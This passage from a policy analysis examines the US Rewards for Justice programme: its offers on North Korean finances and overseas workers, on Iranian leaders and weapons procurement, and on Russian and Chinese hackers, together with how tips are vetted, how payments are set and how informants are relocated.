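| After August 2017 | $5 million | People and firms that help North Korea evade sanctions | Disruption of finances | Hotham |
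| July 2022 | $10 million, up from $5 million | State-linked hackers who attack critical American systems | Identification or location | Security Affairs |
| November 2022 | $5 million | Weapons proliferation, money laundering and hacking | Disruption of finances | Ching |
| April 2023 | $5 million for Sim, $500,000 each for others | Money laundering and sanctions evasion | Arrest or conviction | VOA |
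| May 2024 | $5 million | Three IT workers known by aliases, and their manager | Disruption of finances | U.S. State Department |
| December 2024 | $5 million | Two IT firms in China and Russia, and 14 people | Disruption of finances | U.S. State Department |
| July 2025 | $15 million in total | Sim and six others | Arrest or conviction in any country | U.S. State Department |
| April 2026 | $5 million | Eight fugitives from the Wang case and a suspected IT worker | Disruption of finances | U.S. Justice Department |
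| April 2026 | $5 million | Transfers of cargo between ships | Disruption of finances | VOA |
| November 2026 | $5 million | Overseas workers and those who employ or support them | Disruption of finances | 조 |

The November 2026 appeal is the least carefully aimed, because it asks for information about the workers as well as their employers. The monitoring team wants host countries to send the workers home, and it found that some of them already owe their government more than they have earned. A tip that gives only a building site's address could get the workers deported while the broker keeps his account and orders replacements. Something similar appears to have happened in China, where between 10,000 and 20,000 workers went home between 2023 and 2025 and about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. The State Department would do better to ask for the contract and the bank details.

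### Freezing the money or catching the man

Sim's case shows how much requiring an arrest can limit an offer. The Emirates canceled his residence visa in 2019 to comply with UN sanctions, but the pandemic delayed his departure by nearly three years. By April 2023, when the United States first advertised a reward for his arrest, he had probably already left. China's foreign ministry has since said it knows nothing of his activities and opposes unilateral American sanctions. Even an informant who knew Sim's street address in Dandong would earn nothing unless Sim traveled to a more cooperative country or China changed its position.

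His money has been easier to reach. American authorities restrained cryptocurrency in connection with his indictment, and the Justice Department later filed a claim to more than $7.74 million of it while he remained free. Prosecutors can bring such a claim against the property itself, so they don't need the owner in court.

VOA's *미 법무부 “북한 IT 인력 연루 몰수 가상자산 94만 달러 관리 중”* describes a smaller case from theft to forfeiture. In March 2024 suspected North Korean IT workers took about $1 million in cryptocurrency from more than 400 users of an American trading app. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea based partly on a source's tip and partly on transfers from addresses belonging to a Russian company that provides North Korea's internet access. When the thieves exchanged the money for Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, its issuer froze the coins at investigators' request. The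 FBI seized them in May. Nobody contested the government's claim, and in November 2026 a judge ordered the forfeiture of about $940,000. VOA did not report any reward for the source, but a tip that leads to such a freeze is the kind the $5 million offer describes.

For a target in North Korea, disruption is therefore a much easier condition to meet than arrest. No foreign police force can arrest anyone in Pyongyang, but the government's money has to leave the country before it can buy foreign parts. In China, an arrest depends on the government, but a bank may freeze a customer's account on its own to protect its access to dollars. Both are harder in Russia, where the government takes part in the labor trade and many banks have already lost their dollar business to sanctions, so they have less to lose by handling the money. An informant there could still be useful if the money passes through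 an exchange in another country or a currency whose issuer can freeze it.

RFJ's maximum also means that disruption can pay more than arrest in most of the July 2025 cases. Information that disrupted Kim Se Un's finances could earn up to $5 million, while information leading to his arrest could earn up to $3 million. For the four men at the bottom of the list, the maximum for disruption is ten times the maximum for arrest. Sim is the only one for whom the maximum for arrest is higher.

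Paying rewards for disruption also has weaknesses. An informant can read about an arrest in a newspaper, but he may never learn that a bank closed an account because of his information. He has to trust the State Department to tell him, and the law does not specify how much disruption earns a reward. A network can also replace a frozen account, sometimes within days, whereas it loses a banker's contacts when he goes to prison. Offering rewards for arrests makes sense when the targets travel, or when they are among the few whose skills North Korea would struggle to replace.

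The hacking offer has the least demanding requirement, since identifying a hacker is enough even if he never leaves Pyongyang and the stolen money is never found. It still has the higher maximum reward, presumably because so few people can connect an online alias with a real officer. The United States may be able to indict him or get a better idea of whom it is facing, but the theft can continue.

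### Two payments of $5 million

RFJ has paid two people $5 million each, the full amount of its standing offer, for information that helped disrupt North Korea's illicit financial networks, according to 조. Their names, what they disclosed, the payment dates and the networks concerned are not public. At least one payment probably came before December 2024, since the U.S. State Department was saying by then that its informants had helped disrupt North Korean revenue. The Secretary of State reports payments to two committees of Congress, which should know more.

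The payments show that the offer is genuine and that the department judged at least two tips to have met its condition. An official choosing the next target would most like to know whether the informants were bankers, brokers or disgruntled employees, but the payments don't reveal that.

The $10 million is small compared with North Korea's income. It is 1.3 to 2.2 percent of what overseas laborers are thought to have earned in 2025, and about a third of one percent of the cryptocurrency and other money stolen in three years. These figures could be used to argue that the program is either trivial or inexpensive.

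The $10 million is what the United States spent and doesn't show how much North Korea lost, so it supports neither conclusion. Paying $5 million for a tip was worthwhile if the tip closed a route like the one that carried $74 million through American banks and the network needed a year to build another, but not if the banker had a new account within days. To show which happened, the department would have to publish how much money each tip froze, how long the network took to find another route and whether its brokers then charged more. It could publish these figures in aggregate without exposing anyone.

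The income estimates are also too rough to show whether a reward is working. Dividing the monitoring team's high figure for revenue by its high figure for workers gives about $7,900 each, and dividing the low figures gives about $12,600. Both are above the $7,500 average for Russia, where wages can be up to five times those in China. A minority of IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may explain the difference. But if the team counted them, its total overlaps with the American estimate of nearly $800 million from IT work in 2024, and the two cannot be added together. North Korea rejects the team's report as a fabrication and describes the work as normal economic cooperation, according to Lee (2026), in *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*. The denial is not a persuasive reason to doubt that the workers are there, but the team's range is so wide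 that a fall in next year's estimate would not be good evidence that a reward had worked.

### Iranian drones, missiles and centrifuges

The offers on Iranian procurement also pay for disruption, but they are tied to an organization rather than to a list of conduct. RFJ's $15 million offers on the drone maker Kimia Part Sivan and on the Revolutionary Guards' finances both depend on the Guards being on the American list of terrorist organizations. The law sets the same general ceiling for North Korean cases, so the State Department chose to advertise three times as much for the Iranian ones.

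This basis covers some suppliers but not others who do the same work. A Chinese company that sells engines to the Guards is a suitable target. If the same company sold missile parts to Iran's defense ministry without the Guards' involvement, the disruption paragraph would not apply. The department would have to treat the sale as organized crime and usually wait for an arrest. For North Korea, any ministry could have placed the order, as long as the trade was on Congress's list.

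The November 2026 nuclear offer of up to $20 million seeks information on equipment and its movement, so suppliers and shippers can answer it as well as scientists. Its most plausible legal basis is the nuclear definition of terrorism, under which a supplier's tip may be easier to reward than a scientist's. If a freight agent reports which container holds centrifuge parts, customs officers can stop it at the next port, and the Secretary can then argue that the tip frustrated the acquisition of a weapon. A scientist's description of a centrifuge hall may not lead to any result that the law rewards.

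## Deciding whether to name individual officers

The State Department can pay a reward for information about a network without anyone finding a particular person. When an offer names a serving officer, the department has to decide what it wants to happen to him. It may want a foreign police force to arrest him, or it may settle for keeping him at home, because an officer pictured on an American reward poster will hesitate to change planes in Frankfurt. It may want to shame his service by showing that outsiders know who he is. Or it may want to learn where he lives, which an air force could use to target him in wartime.

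The condition for payment usually shows the aim of naming someone. The reward for the North Korean banker Sim Hyon-sop required arrest or conviction, while rewards for Iran's leaders have required only "identification or location", so the Secretary of State can pay for an address even if nobody acts on it. Naming a person can also be a way to get information about a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reward Up To $15 Million for Information on Hossein Hatefi Ardakani* (2024) named an Iranian businessman in its title but offered the money for information that would help disrupt the Revolutionary Guards' finances. Someone who exposed one of his front companies in Malaysia or Hong Kong could earn it without knowing where he was.

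### The lists of March and August 2026

RFJ published its first list on March 13, two weeks after American and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. It offered up to $10 million for information on ten officials. It named six of them: Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei; Ali Asghar Hejazi and Yahya Rahim Safavi, who worked in the Supreme Leader's office; the security chief, Ali Larijani; the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib; and the interior minister, Eskandar Momeni. It listed the other four, including the commander of the Guards, only by title. Washington apparently did not know some of the names, according to WDEF's *U.S. offers up to $10M for info on supreme leader*.

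Barron (2026) described the offer as seeking information that could lead to the leaders' capture. Bernama's *US offers up to US$10M reward for information on Iranian leaders* (2026) gave the condition as identification or location, which matches the law. RFJ also mentioned relocation and took tips through Tor and the messaging app Signal.

The State Department said the ten men "command and direct various elements" of the Guards. It needed to make a claim like this to bring them under the paragraph on key leaders of terrorist organizations. The Supreme Leader commands the Guards, so he qualifies. Khatib is harder to include because the Intelligence Ministry is separate from the Guards.

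A tip about someone's location is worth most when they are hiding. Nobody had seen Mojtaba Khamenei in public since the strikes. However, *US offers reward for information on Iran's supreme leader, senior officials* (Jones, 2026) reports that Larijani attended a rally in Tehran on the day RFJ listed him. Two days later, he called the listing "a normal matter" and quoted a saying attributed to Imam Hussein that death is happiness and life with oppressors is misery, according to Kurdistan24's *Top Iranian Security Official Rejects U.S. Reward List*.

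Israel killed Larijani and Khatib within days, according to NPR's *Iran confirms the death of its intelligence chief* (2026). No available report links either death to a tip. Israel also killed Gholamreza Soleimani, the head of the Basij militia, who was not on the American list, on the same night as Larijani. But during an air campaign, a man's location can be used to target him, whatever the buyer intends. An Iranian who sent RFJ an address that week could not know whether the State Department would share it. Whether Washington could lawfully do so would depend on the law of targeting and the immunity of officials.

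On March 20 RFJ advertised "five more chances to submit a tip", according to Iran International's *US offers up to $10 million reward for information on IRGC leaders* (2026). The five were Ahmad Vahidi, now named as commander of the Guards; Ali Abdollahi, who ran a central military headquarters; Sa'id Aghajani, the drone commander; Hamidreza Lashgarian, the cyber chief; and Majid Khademi, the intelligence chief. An Israeli airstrike killed Khademi in early April. By then, three of the eleven men RFJ had named in March were dead.

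On August 24 RFJ advertised the same five names, including Khademi's. Israel's defense minister and the Guards had confirmed his death, and the Guards had buried him publicly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US targets Iranian IRGC leaders with Rewards for Justice program*. Abdollahi had moved earlier that month to head the conventional military, which is not part of the Guards. If he no longer held a senior post in the Guards, the Secretary might have had no legal basis to pay for information on his location. RFJ also listed the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council only by title, although the Supreme Leader had recently appointed Mohsen Rezaee to the job.

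The August offer again promised up to $10 million, with possible relocation, for identifying or locating those listed (Gokmen 2026). It came out on the same day as a large package of American sanctions on Iran (NDTV Profit 2026). Ynet's *US puts $10 million bounty on Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) described the Supreme Leader as a new addition, although RFJ had first listed him five months earlier. The old names and the timing suggest that publicity was a large part of the purpose. If so, the offer hurt RFJ's credibility, because an Iranian deciding whether to risk his life by sending a tip could reasonably doubt that RFJ was keeping track of the tips it received.

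No payout is publicly known for any of these offers. Iran's government seems to have said little about the March list at first, beyond Larijani's remark. It protested much more formally in November about the offer on its nuclear program, which named nobody. Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026) reported a strong condemnation. According to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026), Araghchi, the foreign minister, wrote to the United Nations and the IAEA, asking the agency's head to protect information gathered in inspections and take the matter to its Board of Governors. The responses differed probably in part because the nuclear offer gave Iran an argument about inspections that other governments might accept, while few would have defended the Guards' commanders.

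### What naming Russians and Chinese achieved

The United States has also named Russian officers and Chinese hackers, and China has named Taiwanese and Americans. American prosecutors had charged everyone in the first four rows of the table.

| Date | Who offered it | Whom it named | Maximum | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | RFJ | Six Russian military intelligence officers | $10 million | The NotPetya attack of 2017, which damaged computers worldwide |
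| September 2024 | RFJ | Five Russian military intelligence officers and a civilian | $10 million | Attacks on Ukrainian government computers before the 2022 invasion |
| March 2025 | RFJ | Eight employees of the Chinese firm i-Soon and two police officers | $10 million | Hacking for China's security services |
| March 2025 | State Department organized crime program | Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, two Chinese hackers | $2 million each | Hacking for profit, partly through sales to clients linked to the Chinese state |
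| April 2025 | Harbin police | Three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency | No stated sum | Attacks on the computers of the Asian Winter Games |
| June 2025 | Guangzhou police | Twenty alleged Taiwanese military hackers | 10,000 yuan, about $1,400 | An attack on a Guangzhou technology company |
| October 2025 | Xiamen police | Eighteen alleged Taiwanese psychological warfare officers | 10,000 yuan | Spreading separatist propaganda |

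Supporters of naming officers say it helps show who carried out an act that a government denies, but the reward itself usually adds little to this. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and prosecutors named the six officers in October 2020, so the charges were already public when RFJ offered money for information on them. Among the Iranians named in reward advertisements, the Supreme Leader was already well known, though the name of the Guards' cyber chief may have been new to outsiders.

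The evidence that naming officers deters attacks is weak. In October 2022, six months after RFJ advertised the reward for information on the six Russians, their unit, known as Sandworm, disrupted electricity in part of Ukraine, according to the security firm Mandiant. Russia was at war by then, so the notice was unlikely to stop that attack. It might have made young programmers less willing to join the unit, but nobody outside Russia has a good way to measure that.

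Restricting travel is a more realistic aim. Once the United States has publicly charged an officer, he risks arrest in any country that extradites people there. He may lose foreign holidays, a posting abroad or a second career with an international company. These losses matter more to a 30-year-old contractor than to a general who already cannot travel because of sanctions.

Publicity also makes an arrest less likely. Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, flew to Belgium in April 2018 to meet an American aviation engineer who was secretly cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested him, and he later received a 20-year sentence in the United States but went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In July 2025, Italian police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man accused of hacking for the same ministry. In both cases, American prosecutors kept the charges secret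 until after the arrest. If RFJ had put either man on a poster, he would probably have stayed in China.

None of the Russian officers in the table is known to have appeared in an American court. An official who thinks a target may still travel should therefore ask prosecutors for sealed charges first, and consider a public reward only once the target can no longer be caught by surprise.

### Rewards in return

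China's notices, like the American ones, include names, photographs and an offer of money. The maximum reward for a Taiwanese officer is $1,400, about one seven-thousandth of RFJ's maximum for a Russian one. That is unlikely to persuade anyone in Taipei to hand over a colleague, so the police probably had other aims. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and by having a city police department issue the notices, it treats Taiwan's officers as ordinary domestic criminals. The notices also warn the officers that China knows who they are and may seek their arrest if they travel to a country friendly to it. Taiwan's defense ministry rejected the accusations, and Washington has not confirmed that the three Americans work for the National Security Agency.

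Critics say that the United States invited the Harbin notice by naming officers first. The timing fits this claim, since the notice appeared about six weeks after the United States offered rewards for information on Chinese hackers in March 2025. But China already paid its own citizens for reports of spies, so it did not need an American model for the reward. The American precedent still makes it harder for Washington to object to the practice itself, so it has to argue instead that its accusations are true and China's are false.

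Iran has gone beyond paying for information. In May 2026 its parliament was considering a bill to pay €50 million to anyone who killed President Trump, according to Iran International's *Iran parliament reviewing bill that proposes €50m reward for killing Trump* (2026). The bill, which had not become law at that point, also covered Israel's prime minister and the head of US Central Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump and Netanyahu Assassination Reward Offered* (2026). Press TV's *Iran Army details $30,000 reward for capturing, killing US troops* (2026) reported that in August an army spokesman promised about $30,000 to anyone who captured or killed an American soldier during a ground invasion, and twice that to women who did so.

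These are poor evidence of imitation, because the lawmaker who announced the bill called it retaliation for the killing of Ali Khamenei, and a reward for killing differs from a reward for a tip. But the difference shrinks when the tip gives a location and the side receiving it is bombing the city, so the two kinds of offer may have looked rather similar to an Iranian official in March.

### Ahmed al-Sharaa and the danger to negotiators

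Syria is the clearest example of an offer hindering diplomacy. In May 2017 RFJ offered up to $10 million for information on Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Muhammad al-Jawlani, who led al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate. He later broke with al-Qaeda and governed part of northwestern Syria, and in 2021 he gave an interview there to American public television. His forces overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on December 8, 2024.

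For seven years RFJ had offered a reward for information on his location. On December 20 Barbara Leaf, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, met him in Damascus and told him that the United States would no longer pursue the reward. She told reporters that it would be incoherent to hold long discussions with him while keeping a bounty on his head.

The State Department could easily end its reward offer for Ahmed al-Sharaa, now Syria's president, because the offer was at its discretion and ending it didn't require a vote in Congress. Ending the sanctions on him took longer, and the United States removed him from its terrorism list only in November 2025. Withdrawing a reward is therefore one of the easier concessions to offer at the start of talks. It can also be used in bargaining later. In March 2025 the United States dropped its rewards for the Taliban's interior minister,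 Sirajuddin Haqqani, and two of his relatives, days after the Taliban released an American prisoner.

Al-Sharaa survived long enough to negotiate, but an official in a country under attack may not. Larijani had taken part in talks with the Trump administration before the war. After Larijani died, Zeid Ra'ad Al-Hussein, a former Jordanian ambassador to Washington, told NPR that Larijani had seemed to be the one person the outside world could talk to. About four days before Larijani's death, RFJ was publicly offering money for information on his location, although it did not kill him.

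Israel also had the coordinates of Araghchi and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, according to a Pakistani source quoted in The Tribune's *Israel took Qalibaf, Araghchi off hit list after ‘Pak request’*. Pakistan told Washington that if they died there would be no one left to talk to, and Washington asked Israel to hold back. American officials said the reprieve was for only four or five days. The New York Times reported that Washington later still feared Israel would kill the two men and wreck the talks, according to Ynet's summary, *US feared Israel would kill Iran negotiators during peace talks* (2026).

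Neither man was on the March or August lists. The State Department may have left them off deliberately, or it may only have found it hard to describe the foreign minister as a leader of the Guards. Either way, Washington avoided offering $10 million for the whereabouts of people it was asking Israel not to kill.

An offer can also slow talks even if no one gets hurt. Qatar and Pakistan have led the effort to end the war, according to AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). A mediator's driver or interpreter who learns where a listed leader is staying has information that RFJ will pay for. The leader's guards know this and can respond by allowing fewer visitors and passing messages through more people.

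### Choosing a name for a weapons offer

A commander's location is seldom the most useful information for an official trying to learn about a weapons program. *IRGC-ASF Key Leaders*, from Rewards for Justice (RFJ), offers up to $15 million for information on leaders of the Guards' Aerospace Force, which develops weapons, produces missiles and drones, and buys equipment for the Guards. RFJ also asks about the force's finances and associated companies. A purchasing clerk can tell from the commander's name which organization RFJ means, and can respond with an invoice without revealing anyone's location.

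The best people to name are those with a commercial role, such as a businessman who runs front companies or an officer who signs purchase orders. Before naming a senior leader, the State Department should ask its diplomats whether they may need to talk to him within a year or two. It should also check the list every month so that it does not offer $10 million for the whereabouts of someone publicly known to be dead.

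## Testing tips and deciding what to pay

조 reported in November 2026 that RFJ pays for a tip sent through its website or encrypted channels only after confirming that the information is credible and made a real contribution. The State Department says little about how it confirms either. The fullest public account is the *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017), in which the department's Office of Inspector General examined the 19 rewards that RFJ paid in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. The table shows the steps a tip went through at that time.

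| Step | Who takes it | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the tip | RFJ staff, who divide the work by region | The channels | How many tips arrive and how many the staff discard |
| Checking it | RFJ staff and other agencies | The requirement that it be credible | The methods, the standard of proof and the time it takes |
| Nominating the informant | A government agency or an embassy | Almost all nominations come from outside the State Department | Whether the informant first wrote to RFJ |
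| Screening the nomination | State Department lawyers and managers, and a Justice Department representative | The aim of protecting open investigations and trials | The advice in each case |
| Recommending a sum | A committee of 13 members | The members, the voting rule and the factors they consider | The votes and reasons in each case |
| Deciding | The Secretary of State, or an under secretary for sums below $100,000 | What the memo recommending a reward must contain | The memos |
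| Paying | The agency that made the nomination | The transfer of funds and the signed receipt | The recipient, and usually the sum |

RFJ had only six employees in 2017, so it could not have investigated many tips by itself. It relies on agencies with their own satellites, intercepts and informants. Those agencies also make almost all the nominations for rewards. In principle, someone the FBI recruited years ago could receive an RFJ reward without having seen an RFJ advertisement, so the number of people paid does not measure how many the advertisements attracted.

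The committee includes the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments. If a majority favors a reward, the members vote on the amount. A member agency can nominate its own informant, which gives it an interest in the result. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, was not a member in 2017. The committee can consult other departments, and it would need to do so for a tip about centrifuges.

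The U.S. Department of State blacked out how it chooses targets and part of how it reviews payments in its *Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023), which was released with papers on the narcotics rewards. It cited a legal exemption for law enforcement techniques. The department has good reason for this secrecy, since a rival service that knew the tests could coach a false informant to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

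The auditors found that all 19 rewards had a legal basis and the required vote and approvals. They did not examine how the nominating agencies had handled the cases, so their finding gives no assurance that the information was true.

They also found that the State Department had not reported payments to Congress as the law requires. It had not reported 13 of the 19 payments individually to the two committees, and it reported the other six between 40 and 74 days late. Ten offices had to clear each report, and some mislaid or overlooked reports. The department did send Congress quarterly spending totals, but these do not show what any informant contributed. State Department OIG has since closed all three of its recommendations, two of them after accepting an alternative to what it had proposed.

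### Setting the amount

The State Department has not published a formula for rewards. Under its manual, the committee should consider how serious the danger to Americans was, how much the information helped, and what risks the informant and the informant's family took. The department's war crimes program also considers how much money the informant and family would need to stay safe, according to VOA. If RFJ does the same, two people who supply the same fact could receive different sums because one has to get a family out of Iran and the other already lives in Dubai.

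The size of a reward also depends on the target's importance. American officials cut the reward for Abu Ayyub Masri, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, from $5 million to $1 million because they thought he had become less effective. They then moved him to a Defense Department program that offered at most $100,000, The Washington Times (2008) reported.

The separate American reward for information on illegal nuclear material has clearer terms. According to FindLaw, the information must be original, and the amount depends partly on how much material investigators recover or could recover, and on how much the information helped. Investigators would find it much harder to put a price on a description of an Iranian tunnel than on recovered uranium, which they can weigh.

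### Four decades of payments

RFJ has paid more than $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984, or about three people a year. Payments were small at first, and by November 2001 it had paid $8 million in 22 cases over seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reward for Bin Laden Enters New League*. The total had reached $100 million by May 2011, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Who Gets The $27 Million Reward Offered For Bin Laden's Capture?* (2011).

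| Date of statement | Total paid since 1984 | Recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | $100 million | Dozens | Ideastream Public Media |
| July 2017 | More than $125 million | More than 80 | State Department OIG |
| November 2022 | More than $250 million | More than 125 | Ching |
| December 2024 | More than $250 million | More than 125 | U.S. State Department |
| November 2026 | More than $250 million | More than 125 | 조 |

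The latest totals give a mean of roughly $2 million per person. Both totals are minimums, so the mean is approximate, and a few large payments probably raise it. The United States reportedly paid $30 million in 2003 to the informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding. Without that payment, the mean falls to about $1.8 million. The 19 rewards in the audit averaged about $1.2 million, and the two North Korean payouts of $5 million were well above all of these averages.

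The totals published in 2022, 2024 and 2026 are all "more than $250 million". This is weak evidence against a large increase, because RFJ wants informants to know that it pays and would probably have announced passing $300 million. RFJ may have paid almost nobody in those four years, but the repeated total doesn't show this, since it would still be true at $290 million and press officers often reuse the last paragraph of an old announcement. The apparent doubling between 2017 and 2022 is also uncertain, because the auditors took their total from RFJ's website, which may have been out of date.

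RFJ had offers worth about $1.2 billion outstanding in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2024). That is nearly five times what it had reported paying since 1984. The department requested no new money for rewards in fiscal year 2025 because it funds them with unspent balances from earlier years. It transfers those balances to an account that also pays for emergency evacuations. The account had about $408 million available in fiscal year 2023, which was enough to pay a $20 million reward but not every reward the department was advertising.

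By January 2019, the narcotics program had paid more than $130 million to 129 people and brought 73 major traffickers to justice, according to the U.S. Department of State. By contrast, RFJ's totals don't show how many arrests, prevented attacks or frozen accounts the $250 million led to.

### Addresses that police could check

RFJ's two best-known successes came from tips about where someone was staying, which the authorities could test within hours by going to the address. In February 1995 an associate of Ramzi Yousef, who organized the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, told American officials that Yousef was in Islamabad, where Pakistani and American agents arrested him. In July 2003 an Iraqi informant led American troops to a house in Mosul where Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, were hiding, and both died in the raid.

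The program has also held four public award ceremonies in the Philippines, including one in 2007 for rewards totaling $10 million, according to CNN Money (2011).

In May 2008 Craig Whitlock of The Washington Post reported that the $25 million rewards for al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had attracted hundreds of anonymous calls but no reliable leads. In roughly two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the program received 22,000 tips about terrorism, none of which had yet produced a concrete result, the Los Angeles Times reported. A criminologist told the newspaper that large rewards attract "pathological liars".

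American officials were sometimes more positive. In February 2005 an embassy spokesman in Islamabad said that 28 people had called over a couple of days in response to new advertisements and that several had given useful information, according to Dawn. The television campaign was two weeks old, so he could not have known what the calls would lead to. Bin Laden remained free for another six years.

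Poor advertising may explain part of the failure. Congressman Mark Kirk told The Washington Times (2005) that many people in Waziristan, where American intelligence suspected bin Laden was hiding, could not read but listened to the radio. But bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, outside the tribal areas, when American forces found and killed him in 2011. Other methods also failed for years. Priest and Tyson reported in *Trail ‘stone cold’ in bin Laden hunt* that the commandos looking for him had gone more than two years without a credible lead from informants, intercepts or satellites.

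The $25 million reward for bin Laden shows that a large offer does not help when the people it reaches don't have the information, and that many of them will still call. A reward for information on a closed weapons program has the same problem. Bin Laden was unusually hard to find, so his case does not show that rewards are useless.

### Why a second check helps so much

As an invented example, suppose an offer about a hidden enrichment plant brings in 1,000 tips, of which ten are true. If analysts use a check that passes 90 percent of true tips and 5 percent of false ones, nine true tips and about 50 false ones will pass. A check that sounds accurate can therefore still leave mostly false tips.

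| Stage | True tips left | False tips left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| After a second check that partly shares a source with the first | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |
| After a second check that only repeats the first | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

With 99 false tips for every true one, a check that passes 90 percent of true tips and 5 percent of false ones will pass about 50 false tips and nine true ones out of 1,000. Each independent check that a tip passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 18, which is 90 percent divided by 5 percent. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one check, and reach 324 to 99 after two.

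The second check is independent of the first if false tips that pass the first are no more likely than other false tips to pass the second. Two agencies can easily run checks that aren't independent without realizing it. Suppose an informant describes ventilation shafts on a mountainside. One agency finds the shafts in satellite photographs, and another finds them in an allied service's report that relied on the same photographs. Anyone with commercial satellite images could have invented the tip, and both agencies would pass it. In the fourth row of the table, the second check passes half of the false tips that passed the first, and three-quarters of the tips that pass both are false. Defectors' fabricated stories can spread in the same way if several agencies repeat one source.

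A better second check would be to look for the payment to the company that supplied the ventilation fans. Someone who had only studied the photographs would be unlikely to guess the right company and date. Analysts could also ask the informant for an unpublished detail they already know, though the question could reveal that knowledge to a false informant.

A rival's counterintelligence service can make false tips harder to detect than an ordinary liar's, because it can match them to what appears in satellite images. If planted tips raised the share of false tips passing each check from 5 to 20 percent, only 17 percent of all tips that passed two independent checks would be true.

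A larger reward can have a similar effect by attracting more false tips. Suppose it doubled the number of true tips to 20 but brought in 10,000 tips altogether. After the first check, analysts would have 517 to examine instead of about 59. After the second, they would have about 16 true tips and 25 false ones, so only 39 percent would be true. The government would have twice as many true tips but would have to investigate ten times as many false ones. The auditors estimated that RFJ spent about $2.7 million administering the $22.7 million in rewards, but that figure leaves out much of the cost of checking tips, which falls to other agencies.

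Nearly one in four of the tips that pass two independent checks is still false. That may be reliable enough to justify pointing a satellite at a building, but not bombing it. The checks also reject about two of the ten true tips, and the people who sent those may have risked their lives. The law requires a tip to produce a result before the state pays for it, which makes it harder for a false informant to collect money, but officials have to decide whether to act on the tip before they know the result.

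### What a payment cannot prove

A payment for a true and useful tip does not show that the money persuaded the informant. Some informants want revenge, protection or an end to the weapons program, and would have come forward without a reward. To measure the effect of reward offers, researchers would need to compare similar targets with and without offers. But Rewards for Justice (RFJ) advertises rewards for targets that the US government particularly wants, so those targets are likely to differ from the ones without offers.

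Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department can pay informants from their own funds, so RFJ's total may leave out payments for similar tips. The total number of tips RFJ has received is not public, so nobody outside the government can calculate how many it needs to get one worth paying for.

Officials can also give a tip too much credit after an operation succeeds. If 200 callers name 200 different towns, one of them may be right by luck, and that call will look like a lead once the fugitive is caught. The agency that nominates the caller may benefit from showing that its informants are valuable. The committee has to consider how likely it is that the information materially helped. To do that well, it would need a dated record of what analysts believed before the tip arrived and what they did differently because of it.

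## Paying and protecting insiders who leave a weapons program

An Iranian scientist who earned RFJ's $20 million could not spend much of it in Iran without someone asking where it came from. He would have to leave, and he would need a way across the border, safety for his relatives, a country that would let him stay, and work there. RFJ's advertisements offer little beyond "possible relocation". The State Department considers protection and relocation as the need arises, 조 reported, but the scientist may need to get out long before his tip earns a reward.

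Some insiders escape because their jobs let them travel. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who worked on biological weapons, also held a post that took him to France. On a trip in 1989 he slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British Embassy in Paris, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). North Koreans without such jobs often have to pay people-smugglers, as the BBC's *South Korea boosts reward for defectors from North to $860,000* noted. A reward paid after the escape can clear a debt to the smuggler, but it comes too late to cover the deposit.

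### Permission to stay in the United States

Congress created one category of the S visa, a temporary visa for informants, specifically for people who qualify for State Department rewards. Under the U.S. State Department's *9 FAM 41.83 Regs/Statutes*, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General must jointly find that the person has critical, reliable information about "a terrorist organization, enterprise, or operation" and has given it, or will give it, to federal law enforcement or a federal court. The person must also be in danger because of it and eligible for a reward. The government can admit up to 50 such informants a year and cannot carry unused places forward, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *S Visa Program Eligibility*. Spouses, parents and children do not count toward the 50.

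The visa's "terrorist" requirement excludes many of the people RFJ seeks information from. A man who sells drone parts to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a listed terrorist organization, fits the requirement well. A North Korean banker could collect a reward but not qualify for the visa, because his information concerns a government's finances. It is unclear whether a centrifuge engineer would qualify, because the visa provision does not adopt the rewards law's nuclear definition of terrorism.

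The visa also lasts no more than three years. Its holder can then stay permanently only if he has received a State Department reward and his information helped prevent a terrorist act against Americans or prosecute someone involved in one. An informant whose tip was true but produced no result could be denied both the reward and permanent residence.

The CIA has had a more flexible power since 1949. Under the U.S. Code's *Admission of essential aliens; limitation on number*, the agency's director, the Attorney General and the head of the immigration service can together admit someone for permanent residence in the interest of national security or the intelligence mission. They can do so even if immigration law would normally bar the person, which matters for a scientist who has spent his career in a hostile state's military. The annual limit of 100 people includes immediate family, according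 to FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 3508*, so it covers about 25 families of four.

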